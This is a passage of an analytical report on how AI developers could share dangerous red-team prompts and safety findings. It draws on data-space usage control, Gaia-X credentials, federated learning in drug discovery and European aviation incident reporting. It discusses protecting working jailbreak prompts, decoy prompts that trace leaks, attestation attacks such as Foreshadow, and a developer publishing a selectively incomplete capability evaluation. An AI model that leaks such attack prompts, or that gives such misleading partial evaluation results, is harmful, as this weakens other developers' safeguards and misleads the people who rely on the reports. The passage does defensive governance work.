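Software that implements such a model usually divides the work between two components, as defined in the *Policy Enforcement Framework* from the Dutch research organisation TNO. An enforcement point intercepts a request for data, and a decision point evaluates the policy to determine whether the enforcement point should let the request through. When B first asks for the prompts, A's connector can do both jobs. When B's engineer later copies a prompt into an email, an enforcement point on B's computer has to intercept the copying.

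Alexander Pretschner and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have worked on this later stage, which they call distributed usage control. TUM's *Overview* explains that protecting data usually means protecting every representation of them. A downloaded picture exists as network packets, as an object in the browser, as pixels and as a cached file. A's prompts would similarly exist in the original file, the model's input, the test log and perhaps a screenshot, so controlling only the original file would leave the rest exposed.

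Some rules also cover several computers at once. *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* gives the example of a rule that no more than three employees may ever read a document. To enforce it, the software has to count readers on every machine that holds a copy. One central system could monitor them all, but this takes a lot of communication, so the paper presents a decentralised approach. It is a lot to ask of a rival, for one file, to install either kind of system everywhere its engineers handle the prompts.

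Fraunhofer's *MY DATA Control Technologies* adds control points to systems such as connectors. These can filter or mask data and enforce restrictions during processing. B's connector could use them to remove the most dangerous prompts before passing the rest to a particular team. The protection ends when the data reach a system without a control point, such as an ordinary text editor.

Software may still detect misuse that it cannot prevent. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes preventive mechanisms, which can deny or delay a request, from detective ones, which matter most when prevention fails. For A's policy, prevention works best until the data is transferred, and after that A has to rely mostly on detection.

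### How well connectors enforce policies in practice

There is little published evidence on how well connectors enforce policies. Dam and colleagues reviewed four open-source connectors in 2023. Only one enforced IDSA's standard classes of usage condition, and it covered nine of the 21. Another came with usage control turned off. A third used its own policy language, and its policies could stop labelled data from leaving the connector or require deletion after 30 days.

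Dam and colleagues reviewed code and documentation, leaving a structured benchmark for later work, and complained that poor documentation made even the review difficult. The results are also more than three years old, and the software is in active development, so they are better evidence of how much work remained in 2023 than of what connectors can do now.

In the Eclipse Foundation's flaw report *Consumer pull transfer token validation does not apply any rules*, a user describes running the Eclipse connector's own example. The connector issued an access token, a digital pass for collecting data, that was meant to expire after ten minutes. The token still worked when the user tried it again after ten minutes, because the connector had checked that it was genuine but not whether it had expired.

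The flaw affected versions from 0.5.0 onward that used an older component for collecting data. A recipient whose permission had ended could keep reading the data and, with some settings, change information on the provider's system. The user rated it medium severity and noted that a newer component avoided the problem. Still, checking an expiry date on the provider's own system is one of the easiest parts of usage control. AI developers should have specialists attack their connectors before using them to share working attacks on models.

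### What protected hardware adds

A cannot see what software B is running, but B's processor can provide evidence of it. In remote attestation, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program loaded into a protected area of the computer and signs it with a key built into the chip or derived from such a key. A sends the key that unlocks the prompts only if the fingerprint matches that of a program it has approved, so B will not receive the key if it has changed the program. The protected area is also designed to stop B's administrators from reading its contents.

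Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo combined this kind of technology with usage policies in *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework*. Their framework could detect tampering with the system that enforced the policies. They applied it to an operating system and to the software through which a company's applications exchange messages.

Protected hardware could let software enforce A's last two clauses, which are otherwise only promises. An approved program could receive the prompts, test B's model with them, report the results and destroy its key after 180 days. B's engineers could not forward or keep the prompts because the prompts would never leave the protected area.

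But attestation shows only which program is running, so somebody A trusts has to check that the program does not reveal the prompts. The hardware can also have flaws. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel's SGX, a widely used form of protected hardware. Anyone with such a key could produce a false attestation. Intel issued fixes, but researchers have kept finding new attacks on this kind of hardware, including some that require physical access to the machine. B would have physical access to its own computers, and a frontier developer employs people who could carry out such an attack. Putting the machine in a neutral data centre would reduce this risk.

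To test B's model, the program has to enter the prompts into it, and B can record them if the model runs on B's ordinary servers. Keeping the prompts from B would therefore require running the model inside the protected area too. For a frontier model, that may mean protecting many processors and the connections between them. B would also have to trust the arrangement with the model, its most valuable secret.

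### When engineers need to read the prompts

Even if all this works, B may need to see the prompts to repair its model. Its engineers would read the ones that succeeded, work out why and write variations. They might then train the model, or a separate filter, to recognise the attack. The engineers would still know the method after 180 days, and might by then be working for another company.

The trained model also retains something of the prompts, which is the purpose of sharing them, but this makes a clause about deleting "every copy" hard to interpret. Park and Sandhu observed that using data creates derivative objects, such as usage logs, that also need protection. A's policy should therefore list what B has to delete, including variations and test logs, and allow B to keep the improved filter. It should also forbid B from training a model to generate similar attacks, since such a model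 could recreate the prompts' method long after B had deleted the file.

IDSA's *Policies* advises that monitoring use and relying on a contract if something goes wrong is enough for low-value data, while sensitive data may justify more expensive protection. A red-team finding can become less sensitive over time. Its prompts need strong protection while other models remain vulnerable, but much less once every developer has fixed its model.

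#### Penalties and audits

A contract can set a fixed penalty for each breach, so A does not have to work out how much a leak cost it. A would still have to show that B was responsible. This could be hard if the attack appears online, because somebody may have discovered it independently or it may have leaked from A. A penalty is also more likely to deter planned misuse by a company than carelessness by one engineer.

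The members could exclude B from future warnings. If B relies on them, losing them might hurt more than a fine. But exclusion would also leave B's users less protected from attacks the other developers know about, so the members might hesitate. A better first step might be to let B receive test results but no prompts until it has corrected the problem.

Audits make it easier to enforce either sanction. After 180 days, an independent auditor could search B's storage and backups for the prompts, check who had opened the file and examine lists of training data. The auditor would see some of B's secrets, so it should tell A only whether B had complied. The auditor could find exact copies fairly easily but might miss a paraphrase, and it could not check what anyone remembers.

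#### Marked copies

A could also make each recipient's copy slightly different, for example by adding a few unique decoy prompts. If B's decoys later appeared online, A would have good evidence that the leak came from B's copy, which would help A enforce a contract.

Two recipients could find the decoys by comparing their files, and someone who rewrote the prompts before publishing them could remove the marks. A could instead vary the wording of the real prompts, but a small change can stop an attack from working, so A would have to retest every version.

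Decoys are less useful for detecting misuse in training. If B's model can complete a decoy that exists nowhere else, B has probably trained a model on it. But the policy allows B to train models to improve safeguards, so the decoy does not show that B had a forbidden purpose.

#### Answers instead of prompts

B may not need the prompts if its model already resists them. In the Eclipse connector, an asset can be a calculation to run later, so a data space can offer the result of a test instead of a file. A neutral evaluator could run A's prompts on B's model and tell B that 36 of the 400 succeeded, most of them by the same method. The evaluator would not give A access to B's model or show B the prompts. Federated learning, which some drug companies have used, goes further by training a shared model without combining the companies' records.

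B learns from the result that it has a problem but may not learn enough to fix it. Developers could test first and release prompts only where necessary. Suppose the evaluator tests eight developers' models and finds that three are vulnerable. Those three would receive only the types of prompt that worked on their models, and the other five would receive nothing. This leaves fewer copies to leak, and the companies that hold them have the strongest reason to keep them secret, because a leak would expose their own models until they finish the repairs.

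This arrangement also makes the deletion clause more practical. A developer that has repaired one model will want to keep the prompts beyond 180 days to check whether the next model is still safe. If the evaluator keeps the set and tests each new model, the developer can delete its copies without losing that check. The evaluator would then hold attacks from several companies, so it would need better security than any single recipient.

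## Gaia-X: checking who takes part and what they claim

A connector can refuse to send data to a company that lacks the right credential, but somebody has to decide which companies get one. Gaia-X has spent six years building a system for this. The system is good at establishing who a company is and which outside body vouches for it, but much weaker at establishing whether the company's statements about itself are true. AI developers would need both kinds of check.

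### From self-description to credential

Suppose a cloud provider in Lyon wants to offer storage through Gaia-X. It first gets a digital certificate from a recognised trust service provider, a company that confirms business identities by checking such things as registration, address and phone number. The cloud provider signs its statements with the key that belongs to this certificate. Gaia-X's June 2026 magazine describes the rest of the process:

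1. The provider states its legal name and the countries of its headquarters and legal address.
2. It submits a registration number, such as its VAT number. A notary service looks this up in an official database and signs the result.
3. It accepts Gaia-X's terms and conditions.
4. It signs its own statements and sends everything to a clearing house.
5. The clearing house checks the bundle against the rules and, if nothing is missing, returns a signed compliance credential.

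A free web tool takes companies through these steps, and Gaia-X expects most teams to finish in one sitting. The provider then describes its storage service in the same way, including its contracts, security and data protection.

Several companies run clearing houses using the same open-source software, and a participant may choose any of them. According to Gaia-X's architecture document, the association set it up this way to offer working checks without becoming a central point that everyone depends on. The clearing houses all use a registry of rules and approved issuers. A data space can also have its software periodically recheck members' credentials and withdraw a membership if an issuer has revoked one of that member's credentials.

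### Standard compliance and the three labels

Standard compliance is the minimum for taking part. A service can also earn one of three labels, which add further conditions. The second and third labels also require outside checks.

| Level | Who vouches for most security claims | Main conditions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard compliance | The provider | A signed description and basic contract, security and transparency rules |
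| Label Level 1 | The provider | EU data protection; the option of a contract under European law |
| Label Level 2 | An outside assessor | The option to keep all customer data in Europe |
| Label Level 3 | An outside assessor | All customer data in Europe; headquarters in Europe; no controlling shareholder from elsewhere |

A provider writes its own declaration, while an outside body issues a certificate after examining the provider. For example, one rule requires providers to handle government requests for customer data properly. For standard compliance or Level 1, the Lyon company can copy the relevant passages from its own procedures into its declaration. For Level 2 or 3, it needs a certificate under a recognised standard, such as the German government's criteria for secure cloud services.

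Under Gaia-X's *Compliance Document*, last revised in May 2026, a clearing house checks that a company's declaration contains the required information, but not that the information is true. The company could therefore describe a procedure that its staff have never followed and still receive the credential.

Even where a higher label normally requires a certificate, a provider may instead declare that it complies with a rule if Gaia-X has recognised fewer than two standards for that rule. The Level 3 rule on keeping data in Europe needs a certificate because two recognised standards cover it. No recognised standard covers the rule against foreign control, so as the document is written, a provider could simply declare that it is not under foreign control.

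Gaia-X also planned to require independent notaries for Levels 2 and 3. These notaries turn paper certificates into signed digital ones. In May 2026 it suspended the requirement until at least three independent notaries are available. Requiring outside checks only works if there are enough organizations to do them, and after six years Gaia-X still had too few notaries.

### Danube: each sector adds its own rules

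Gaia-X launched the third version of its framework, Danube, at its summit in Porto in November 2025. Earlier versions centred on Gaia-X's own rules, which it wrote largely for cloud services. Danube lets a sector or region appoint a custodian, usually an industry body, to write additional rules and choose who may certify compliance with them. *European Initiative for Data Sovereignty Released a Trust Framework* quotes Gaia-X's chief operating officer, who told InfoQ this was "bring your own rules". Members of such a scheme still need a Gaia-X identity, but their services no longer need Gaia-X's labels.

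In DECADE-X, the aerospace and defence industry is adding its own rules to the Gaia-X framework. The nuclear industry's Data4NuclearX project also builds on Gaia-X. Both industries handle information that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so their projects are a closer comparison for AI safety than a catalogue of cloud storage.

Danube also gives data spaces a standard way to trust each other's issuers. Each data space publishes what it certifies, which credentials it accepts as proof and who may issue them. Another data space can then accept some of those issuers for some purposes. An American AI scheme might accept a British evaluator's certificates for cybersecurity tests but not for biological ones, and the British scheme would not have to accept American certificates in return. Gaia-X's technical and operating chiefs argue in the magazine that ecosystems will rarely accept a single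 foreign clearing house. There is also a practical obstacle, since some national company registers answer queries only from domestic companies or internet addresses.

Much of this was still a plan in 2026. In June the two executives proposed building a complete sector extension with an established ecosystem in time for the November summit. That month El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reported that Gaia-X had given lower priority to its promise to link data spaces. Under a new chief executive, and with European recovery funds running out, Gaia-X would spend 2027 putting its existing technology into production and applying it to AI agents.

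### Early hopes for a European cloud

The German and French economy ministers launched Gaia-X in June 2020 with 22 founding members. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were on their way to around 70% of the European cloud market, and many people hoped Gaia-X would produce a rival. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, recalled in *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering* that there was confusion about the project, with some people speaking of an "Airbus of the cloud" and others of a federation of existing services.

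In April 2021 the board had to decide on membership applications from all over the world. Scaleway accepted that foreign companies could join but wanted to exclude those with a foreign government among their shareholders. Gaia-X admitted the three American giants and several Chinese companies, while reserving board seats for Europeans. According to Scaleway, the large providers then sent the technical committees more proposals and comments than the European members could answer. Scaleway had about 400 employees and faced some 100 meetings a month. It announced its departure in November 2021.

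Scaleway competes with the companies it blamed and had recently lost its own board seat, so its account is hardly neutral. But others had similar worries. Clever Cloud, another French provider, stayed in Gaia-X but told Computer Weekly, for *Growing pains*, that the aim had shifted from a "European data ecosystem" to "a data ecosystem in Europe". The analyst firm Forrester, in *Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud*, found little beyond limited proofs of concept. The software developer Bert Hubert went further, arguing in *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned* that the project's existence was holding back progress. In 2025 EuroStack, which campaigns for European digital infrastructure, quoted a former Gaia-X chief executive admitting that the project had perhaps been "too ambitious".

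Gaia-X's defenders reply that it was never supposed to run a cloud. A Gartner analyst made this point to Computer Weekly in 2021, adding that Europe needed foreign technology anyway. The association gave Hubert much the same answer, and Ulrich Ahle, its chief executive until recently, rejected the charge of failure in *Gaia-X Lives*. The developers of Sovereign Cloud Stack, an open-source cloud platform, also stayed with Gaia-X. In *We continue to work on Gaia-X for more digital sovereignty*, Urban, Kronlage-Dammers and colleagues (2021) described Gaia-X's purpose as enabling data ecosystems based on common rules.

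The defence is only partly convincing. The founding ministers' stated goals, such as data sovereignty and portability, fit a rulebook at least as well as a cloud. But Forrester points out that the original plan was to deliver working prototype services by summer 2021, which goes beyond a rulebook. *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2025), a scholarly study, concludes that Gaia-X changed its approach as it confronted the dominant providers and came to rely on "compliance by design". Gaia-X has done considerably better at writing and checking rules than at competing with Amazon.

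A scheme for AI developers could repeat both mistakes. If some founders expect a warning service and others expect a regulator, the scheme will disappoint one group whatever it builds. Reserving votes for smaller members would not help them much if only the largest companies had staff to attend the meetings. Paying a secretariat to draft the rules and limiting the number of working groups might help them more than extra votes.

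### Services, labels and use cases in 2026

In June 2026 Gaia-X counted over 600 cloud and edge services in the catalogue of CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers. Fourteen of these services met Label Level 3. Gaia-X also counted more than 200 use cases in its flagship projects.

The first figure shows that providers are willing to describe their services in a common format, but not how many customers have used the catalogue or whether any chose a service because of its credential. Only about 2% of the services have the highest label, partly because its rules exclude providers based outside Europe, however good their security is. We therefore can't tell much from that percentage about how many services would pass the security rules alone.

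The use cases are even harder to interpret, because a use case may be anything from a demonstration to a service that companies rely on every day. Gaia-X's own priorities suggest that many are closer to demonstrations. In the same magazine, Ahle described the current task as making data spaces operational and economically viable. In October he told El Español, in the interview *Los espacios de datos tienen que sobrevivir* (2026), that data spaces must survive once public money runs out. The number of paying participants would be better evidence, as would the number of exchanges that went ahead only because a credential had settled a doubt.

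### Proving security before receiving an attack

Developer A, in the earlier example, would send its 400 dangerous prompts only to vetted developers. That vetting could follow Gaia-X's method. An approved assessor would inspect the systems where developer B plans to keep the prompts, check who can open them and whether copying leaves a trace, and sign a certificate. A clearing house would confirm that the assessor is on the approved list and issue a credential, perhaps valid for a year. A's connector would require this credential before negotiating.

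A would learn that B had passed the assessment, when, and under which rules. B would not have to show A the assessor's report, which might reveal weaknesses in B's defences. Yassir Sellami, an engineer at Gaia-X, has proposed a method in which the provider's usage policy automatically generates a request for evidence, and the recipient's digital wallet returns only the facts the policy requires.

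Two of Gaia-X's rules would be worth copying. First, a label applies to a particular service, not to the whole company. An AI certificate should be equally specific, because a secure data centre doesn't protect the prompts if the red team keeps them on laptops. Second, a combined service gets the lowest label level held by any service it depends on. If B tests the prompts on rented servers, those servers should have to pass too.

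The outside check could depend on how dangerous the shared information is. A declaration might be enough to receive a general description of a weakness, but receiving a working attack should require a certificate. Under Danube, an AI custodian could omit the European ownership rules, and it should, because they would exclude American and Chinese developers regardless of their security.

A certificate records what an assessor found on the day of the inspection. It cannot guarantee that B is secure today, because someone may have broken in since. Gaia-X's terms require participants to update their credentials when technical or organisational facts change. For AI developers, this duty should include reporting a break-in within hours, so that the scheme can suspend the credential before anyone sends another finding.

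### Accrediting outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need checking too. Gaia-X has detailed criteria for approving assessors where existing standards leave a gap. Applicants must show that they have expertise, a policy against commercial pressure, protections for confidential information, and procedures for complaints and appeals. For several standards, they must also have completed at least two assessments of cloud providers in the past 12 months. Approved assessors meet yearly so that they interpret the rules the same way.

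Most of this could apply to companies that test AI models, but an impartiality policy would be harder to follow because evaluators of frontier models have only a handful of possible clients, while cloud assessors have many. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may lose both its fee and its access to the next model. Paying evaluators from a common fund, and letting the scheme assign them, would reduce this pressure.

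Requiring recent experience could also keep out new teams, because they cannot gain experience if developers may hire only approved ones. This matters because there may be only three or four teams able to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The scheme could let new teams work alongside approved evaluators at first. It should also approve each team for particular subjects, because a team skilled in testing network attacks may know nothing about pathogens.

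Gaia-X dealt with its shortage of notaries by making them optional. That is tolerable for cloud storage, but an AI scheme that made security assessors optional would be sending working attacks to companies based only on their own claims about their security. Until enough assessors are available, it would be safer to share only test results and hold back the attacks.

### Signing results and reports

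A Gaia-X label is a small signed file that lists the company, the service, the version of the rules, the clearing house that issued it, and its start and expiry dates. An evaluation result could use almost the same format, with the exact version of the model in place of the service and the version of the test in place of the version of the rules. Recipients would then know whether two scores came from the same test, and when a score had become too old to rely on.

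Gaia-X also requires a digital fingerprint of any document that a claim refers to. A developer could publish a signed summary with the fingerprint of the full report and later show the report to a few recipients, who could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the same, unaltered report.

Gaia-X's checks could not confirm that an AI evaluation report was complete. Suppose developer C tests whether its new model can break into a computer network. The model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts when it can only write text, and in 41 of 100 when it can also run programs. C signs and shares a report of the first test alone. A clearing house would accept the report because the signature is valid, the fingerprint matches and every required field is filled in. Developer D, whose model is similar, sees a success rate of 2% and postpones new safeguards, even though nothing in C's report is false. The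 checks would also miss a mistake. If an engineer had miscounted and written 2 instead of 12, the signature would still be valid.

C could reduce the first problem by signing a list of planned tests before running any of them, so that any missing result would be obvious. This would not reveal a test that C never listed. An outside evaluator that ran the tests itself would give stronger evidence if it could choose the model's settings and see the records of every attempt.

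A signature does make C answerable for its report, because C cannot later deny having sent it. When Gaia-X learns of an inaccurate statement that breaks its rules, it marks the signing key as untrusted. Among AI developers this penalty could backfire, because the others might then ignore an urgent and accurate warning from C. It would be better to put a visible note on C's later reports and have an outside party check its next few evaluations.

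Signatures also conflict with anonymous reporting, which a developer may want for a near miss. A trusted third party could check C's signature, remove C's name and add its own signature, so that recipients would know only that a genuine member had sent the report. Recipients could then question C only through the third party, which would need staff who understood the systems well enough to notice what a report had left out.

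## Drug discovery and aviation safety: two pools among direct rivals

Direct competitors took part in both MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project, and Data4Safety, a European aviation programme. Bayer competes with Novartis, and Ryanair with easyJet, so the members could not rely on the trading relationships that support Catena-X. Neither project is a data space in the strict sense, because the companies in MELLODDY kept their records under their own control and never exchanged them, and the members of Data4Safety send theirs to a central store run by a trusted third party.

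### Ten drug companies and one model

Drug companies test huge numbers of compounds to find the few that act on a disease without harming the patient. A model that predicts the test results lets chemists make and test fewer compounds, and it usually predicts better when trained on more data. But companies treat their results as trade secrets, because patents do not yet protect most of them. In MELLODDY, a three-year project with European public funding, ten companies trained a model on all their results without showing those results to one another. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács et al., 2022) describes how they did it.

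The companies had more to protect than their promising drugs. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, a 2021 paper from the project, even the similarity between two companies' compounds is sensitive. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, notes that companies often refuse to share compounds that failed. A failed compound can show rivals what a company has been researching, much as a near miss can reveal what an AI developer is building.

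The model needed uniform data, so the companies agreed on a manual for preparing it and all ran the same software. The software put chemical structures into a standard form, checked for implausible values and dropped tests with too few results. Each company also removed the names of its tests and their biological targets, leaving only numbered columns.

The companies supplied about 100 million measurements from over 40,000 laboratory tests on some 20 million compounds, plus about 2 billion simpler measurements to help with training. The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), puts the total at more than 2.6 billion data points.

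### How federated learning works

In a simple case of compute-to-data, an outsider sends code to count how many of a company's compounds damaged liver cells and gets back only the number. The company has to inspect the code first, because malicious code could copy the data into the result. In MELLODDY, an outside firm audited the platform and each company's security experts examined the findings. After that, every change to the code needed review by at least three companies.

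Federated learning repeats this many times to train a model. Each round in MELLODDY went roughly like this:

1. Every company starts with the same copy of the shared part of the model.
2. Each company takes a batch of its own compounds, has the model predict their test results and compares the predictions with the real results.
3. From the errors, its computers calculate how far to raise or lower each number in the model. These corrections are called an update.
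4. Each company sends its update for the shared part to a central server, which adds up all ten.
5. The server returns the sum, and every company corrects its copy in the same way.

A typical training run went through the data about 20 times, in 50 or 80 batches each time, for a total of at least 1,000 rounds. Each company's data stayed in its own account with Amazon's cloud service, so they were "in house" only in the sense that the company controlled them.

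The shared part of the model, the trunk, turns a description of a compound's structure into features that help predict the results of many kinds of test. Each company added a private part, the head, which turns these features into predictions for its own tests. The heads never left their owners, so no company had to reveal which tests it ran. The companies could still learn from each other's chemical data through the trunk, even though few of their tests overlapped.

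### What an update can give away

An update comes from private data and may reveal some of it. The researchers tested this with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who already knows a compound tries to find out whether a company used it in training. Given a single company's update, the attack was over 90% accurate. A rival could therefore have checked a list of compounds to learn which ones the company had tested. Oldenhof and colleagues gave this risk their highest severity rating because such an attack could reveal a company's business strategy.

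The researchers rejected differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual records, because it made the model too inaccurate. They chose secure aggregation, which lets the server add up the updates without seeing any individual update. It is a simple form of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. More general methods can handle almost any calculation, but the researchers considered them impractical for so much data.

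Three AI developers could use the same trick to learn their total number of incidents. Suppose A had 12 last year, B had 7 and C had 21. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. A and B choose 30, A and C choose 45, and B and C choose 18.

| Developer | Real count | Secret numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +30, +45 | 87 |
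| B | 7 | −30, +18 | −5 |
| C | 21 | −45, −18 | −42 |
| Total | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The server adds 87, −5 and −42 and gets 40, but it cannot work out any developer's count. A real system draws the secret numbers from a much larger range, so the server cannot guess a count from the size of a message. MELLODDY also hid the total from the server by having every company add a further number that only the companies knew. If A, B and C each add 50, the server gets 190, and the developers subtract 150 to get 40.

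A can still subtract its own 12 from the total of 40 and learn that B and C had 28 incidents between them. If B then tells A its count, A knows C's as well. If C withdraws and the others repeat the calculation, the total falls to 19, which reveals that C had 21. For this reason, MELLODDY required every company to take part in every round. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts under which companies may join or leave only in groups.

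Nobody can check the inputs either. Suppose C enters 3 incidents instead of 21. A and B see a total of 22 and believe it, while C adds back the missing 18 to get the true total. MELLODDY's security analysis assumed that members would enter honest data, since a company that entered false data would probably damage its own model most. An AI developer that understated its incidents would lose nothing, so an auditor would have to compare the number it entered with its internal records.

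Secure aggregation also makes it harder to see who contributes useful data. Oldenhof and colleagues describe the private scoring of contributions as largely unexplored. A pool of AI developers that rewarded good contributions would face this problem immediately.

### Small gains, unevenly spread

MELLODDY measured its success as the share of the distance to a perfect score that the joint model covered:

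*gain = (joint model's score − company's own score) ÷ (1 − company's own score)*

The typical gain was 4% for sorting compounds into active and inactive and 2% for estimating how active they were. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, calls the improvements modest and reports that the companies' own models started at 0.6 to 0.8 on the sorting task. A company at 0.70 would therefore have reached about 0.712. The range of compounds for which the model could make confident predictions grew more, by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the review.

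The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears a drug). This may be because every company needs to know these properties, whereas tests of a drug's effect on a disease differ more between companies. More data kept improving the model, but by less and less.

Even large contributors benefited, according to *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, another 2026 review, though the company with the most data might seem to have the least reason to join. The platform paper reports that all ten companies improved on every measure. The results paper says more cautiously that each company improved on its classification "and/or" regression models.

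These scores come from compounds the researchers held back for testing, so they do not show that anyone has found a better drug. But the computing budget for the final year was only about $1.2 million for all ten companies, in an industry that spends billions on developing a drug. Even a 4% gain could be worth that, though the $1.2 million leaves out staff time for preparing the data.

### After the funding ended

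When the project ended in 2022, all ten companies intended to use the models internally. The partners published code from the project, and Oldenhof and colleagues reported interest in using the platform further.

*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, a 2026 news feature, describes two more recent efforts with other organisers. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. In FAITE, five companies are piloting federated learning for drugs such as antibodies. One of them, Amgen, also took part in MELLODDY. So the method remained in use after the public funding ended, but the FAITE companies are still finding out what their pilot can offer.

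TuneLab gives companies a clear reason to contribute, since they get access to useful models in exchange for data. But it also puts one competitor in charge of the pool, which AI developers would probably find hard to accept if the pool held records of their failures.

Drug companies have been more open about safety. In eTRANSAFE, another European project, they shared information from over 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (2025). Rivals may be more willing to share safety data than data that might lead to a new product. This distinction is less clear for AI developers, because a record of how a model fails often also describes what it can do.

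### How European aviation reports its near misses

Airlines have less choice about sharing safety information. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, covers any event, including a near miss, that endangers an aircraft or the people on it, or could do so if not corrected. The regulation states that its only aim is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to attribute blame.

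Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and ground staff must report listed types of event that may pose a significant risk, such as near collisions and system malfunctions. Every airline must also have a voluntary reporting system for other hazards and for staff who have no duty to report.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also received 700 confidential safety reports in 2024, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025), and it treats the rising number as a sign that people accept the system. A rise could also mean that more is going wrong, but few people would report to a body they distrusted.

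Suppose a pilot takes off with too little engine power and barely clears the end of the runway. She has 72 hours to tell her airline, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the airline's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its first results and planned corrections within 30 days of her report. The final results are normally due within three months of her report. The authority enters the report in a national database and must copy it to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it. If other countries may need to act, the authority must alert them as soon as possible.

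Regulators and accident investigators can search the whole repository online, but airlines and manufacturers have to request information, state what they want it for and keep it confidential. Information that does not concern their own equipment, operations or field of activity normally comes only in aggregated or anonymous form, so an airline usually learns from a rival's mistake through a regulator that has read the report. AI developers could accept a similar rule more easily than one that let competitors see their reports.

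The law distinguishes between removing people's names and making a report anonymous. National databases must not contain people's names or addresses, but they do record the airline and the aircraft's registration, so analysts can follow one aircraft's history. An anonymous report also leaves out the company's name and any detail from which a reader could infer who was involved. Such details might make up most of a report about a frontier model.

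Employers may not punish staff for what they report. In general, authorities may not use a report against its author in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, or start proceedings over an unintended breach they learned of only from the report. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence, and national criminal law takes precedence. Other people can still sue for damages.

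These rules protect individuals better than companies. They would do more for an AI engineer who feared her employer than for an AI company that feared a lawsuit. Airlines also face the risk of lawsuits, but they report anyway because the law requires it.

### Data4Safety: pooling flight data

Flight data can reveal problems that nobody noticed and so nobody reported. EASA's Data4Safety programme combines this data with safety reports, air traffic data and weather data. Its members hope to see patterns across Europe that would look like isolated events to a single airline.

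EASA listed 59 members of Data4Safety in October 2024. They included 14 airlines, Airbus and Boeing, eight airports, 24 national authorities, and associations of pilots and air traffic controllers. The airlines operate about 1,935 aircraft, or 29% of Europe's commercial fleet, according to figures in *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)*, a briefing by the programme's IT lead (Kinders, 2025). Membership is voluntary. Lufthansa signed the founding charter in 2017, according to EASA's *Data4Safety*, but is not on the 2024 list.

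#### Who holds the data and what members see

A trusted third party under contract to EASA collects, protects and processes the data. The work currently involves the consultancy ALG and the technology company Paradigma Digital. The data are stored on Microsoft's cloud service in Frankfurt, and a panel of members supervises the contractor. EASA chose the contractor and has its own users on the platform, so the airlines also have to trust the programme's rules, which forbid using the data commercially or to target a particular company or person for oversight.

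Members see safety indicators on dashboards and can compare themselves with others through "blind benchmarking". An airline might learn that it makes more unstable landings than average, but not which airlines do better. A member can, however, allow others to see data under its name. The contractor also supports joint studies by data scientists and the members' experts.

The programme's safeguards include a "rule of three", which appears to mean that it shows a figure only if at least three airlines contributed to it. If only two airlines flew to an airport, each could subtract its own data from the total and learn the other's, just as in the incident count above. As more airlines join, more airports meet the rule. A pool of four or five AI developers would often have too few contributors to show anything about a particular type of failure.

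#### What it has found

The first two studies were to examine incorrect altimeter settings and poor take-off performance, according to EASA's *2024 – An exciting year ahead for Data4Safety* (2024). Aircraft altimeters work out height from air pressure, so the crew has to enter the correct local pressure. BEA, the French air accident authority, investigated an Airbus A320 with 172 passengers that nearly hit the ground on approach after air traffic control gave its crew the wrong pressure setting. Nobody was hurt. With data from many airlines, analysts could look for flights on which the same kind of error went unnoticed because it was smaller.

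EASA expected to give members the first results during 2024. But its public accounts from 2024 and 2025 focus more on what the platform can do than on hazards it has found. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), for instance, mentions that analysts can now compare cybersecurity events with safety events. Members may have learned more, since the results are confidential unless the steering board releases them. Outsiders have good evidence that competing airlines will pool sensitive data, but little evidence that the pool has made flying safer.

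It has also taken a long time. EASA began a feasibility study in 2015 and planned to start full operation in 2020, but later moved that date to 2026. The current platform entered service in June 2024. Much of the early work went into winning trust, because EASA recognised that companies would "simply not share" data if they thought it would not be kept safe or could be misused.

### Keep the data or hand them over?

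| Question | MELLODDY | Data4Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Ten companies, all present in every round | Airlines, authorities and others, admitted in groups |
| What leaves the owner? | Masked updates to part of a model | Flight data and safety reports |
| What binds the recipient? | Mainly the mathematics, backed by contracts | Law, contracts and programme rules |
| Who checks? | An outside auditor and the companies' own experts | A panel of members |
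| Why contribute? | Better predictions for one's own compounds | Benchmarks and studies that no airline could produce alone |

MELLODDY's method reduced how much members had to trust each other, but it meant nobody could look at all the data when something seemed wrong. Only one contact at each company could enter that company's part of the platform, so outside engineers had to help with faults they could not see. One company's mistake could also force all the others to repeat their work.

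A trusted third party can investigate odd records, correct errors and reanalyze old data to answer new questions. When a new type of failure appears, the third party can check earlier reports for signs of it. Under MELLODDY's method, every owner would first have to approve and run a new calculation. But a single mistake by the third party, or a single successful attack on it, can expose every member's data.

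### Few failures, told in prose

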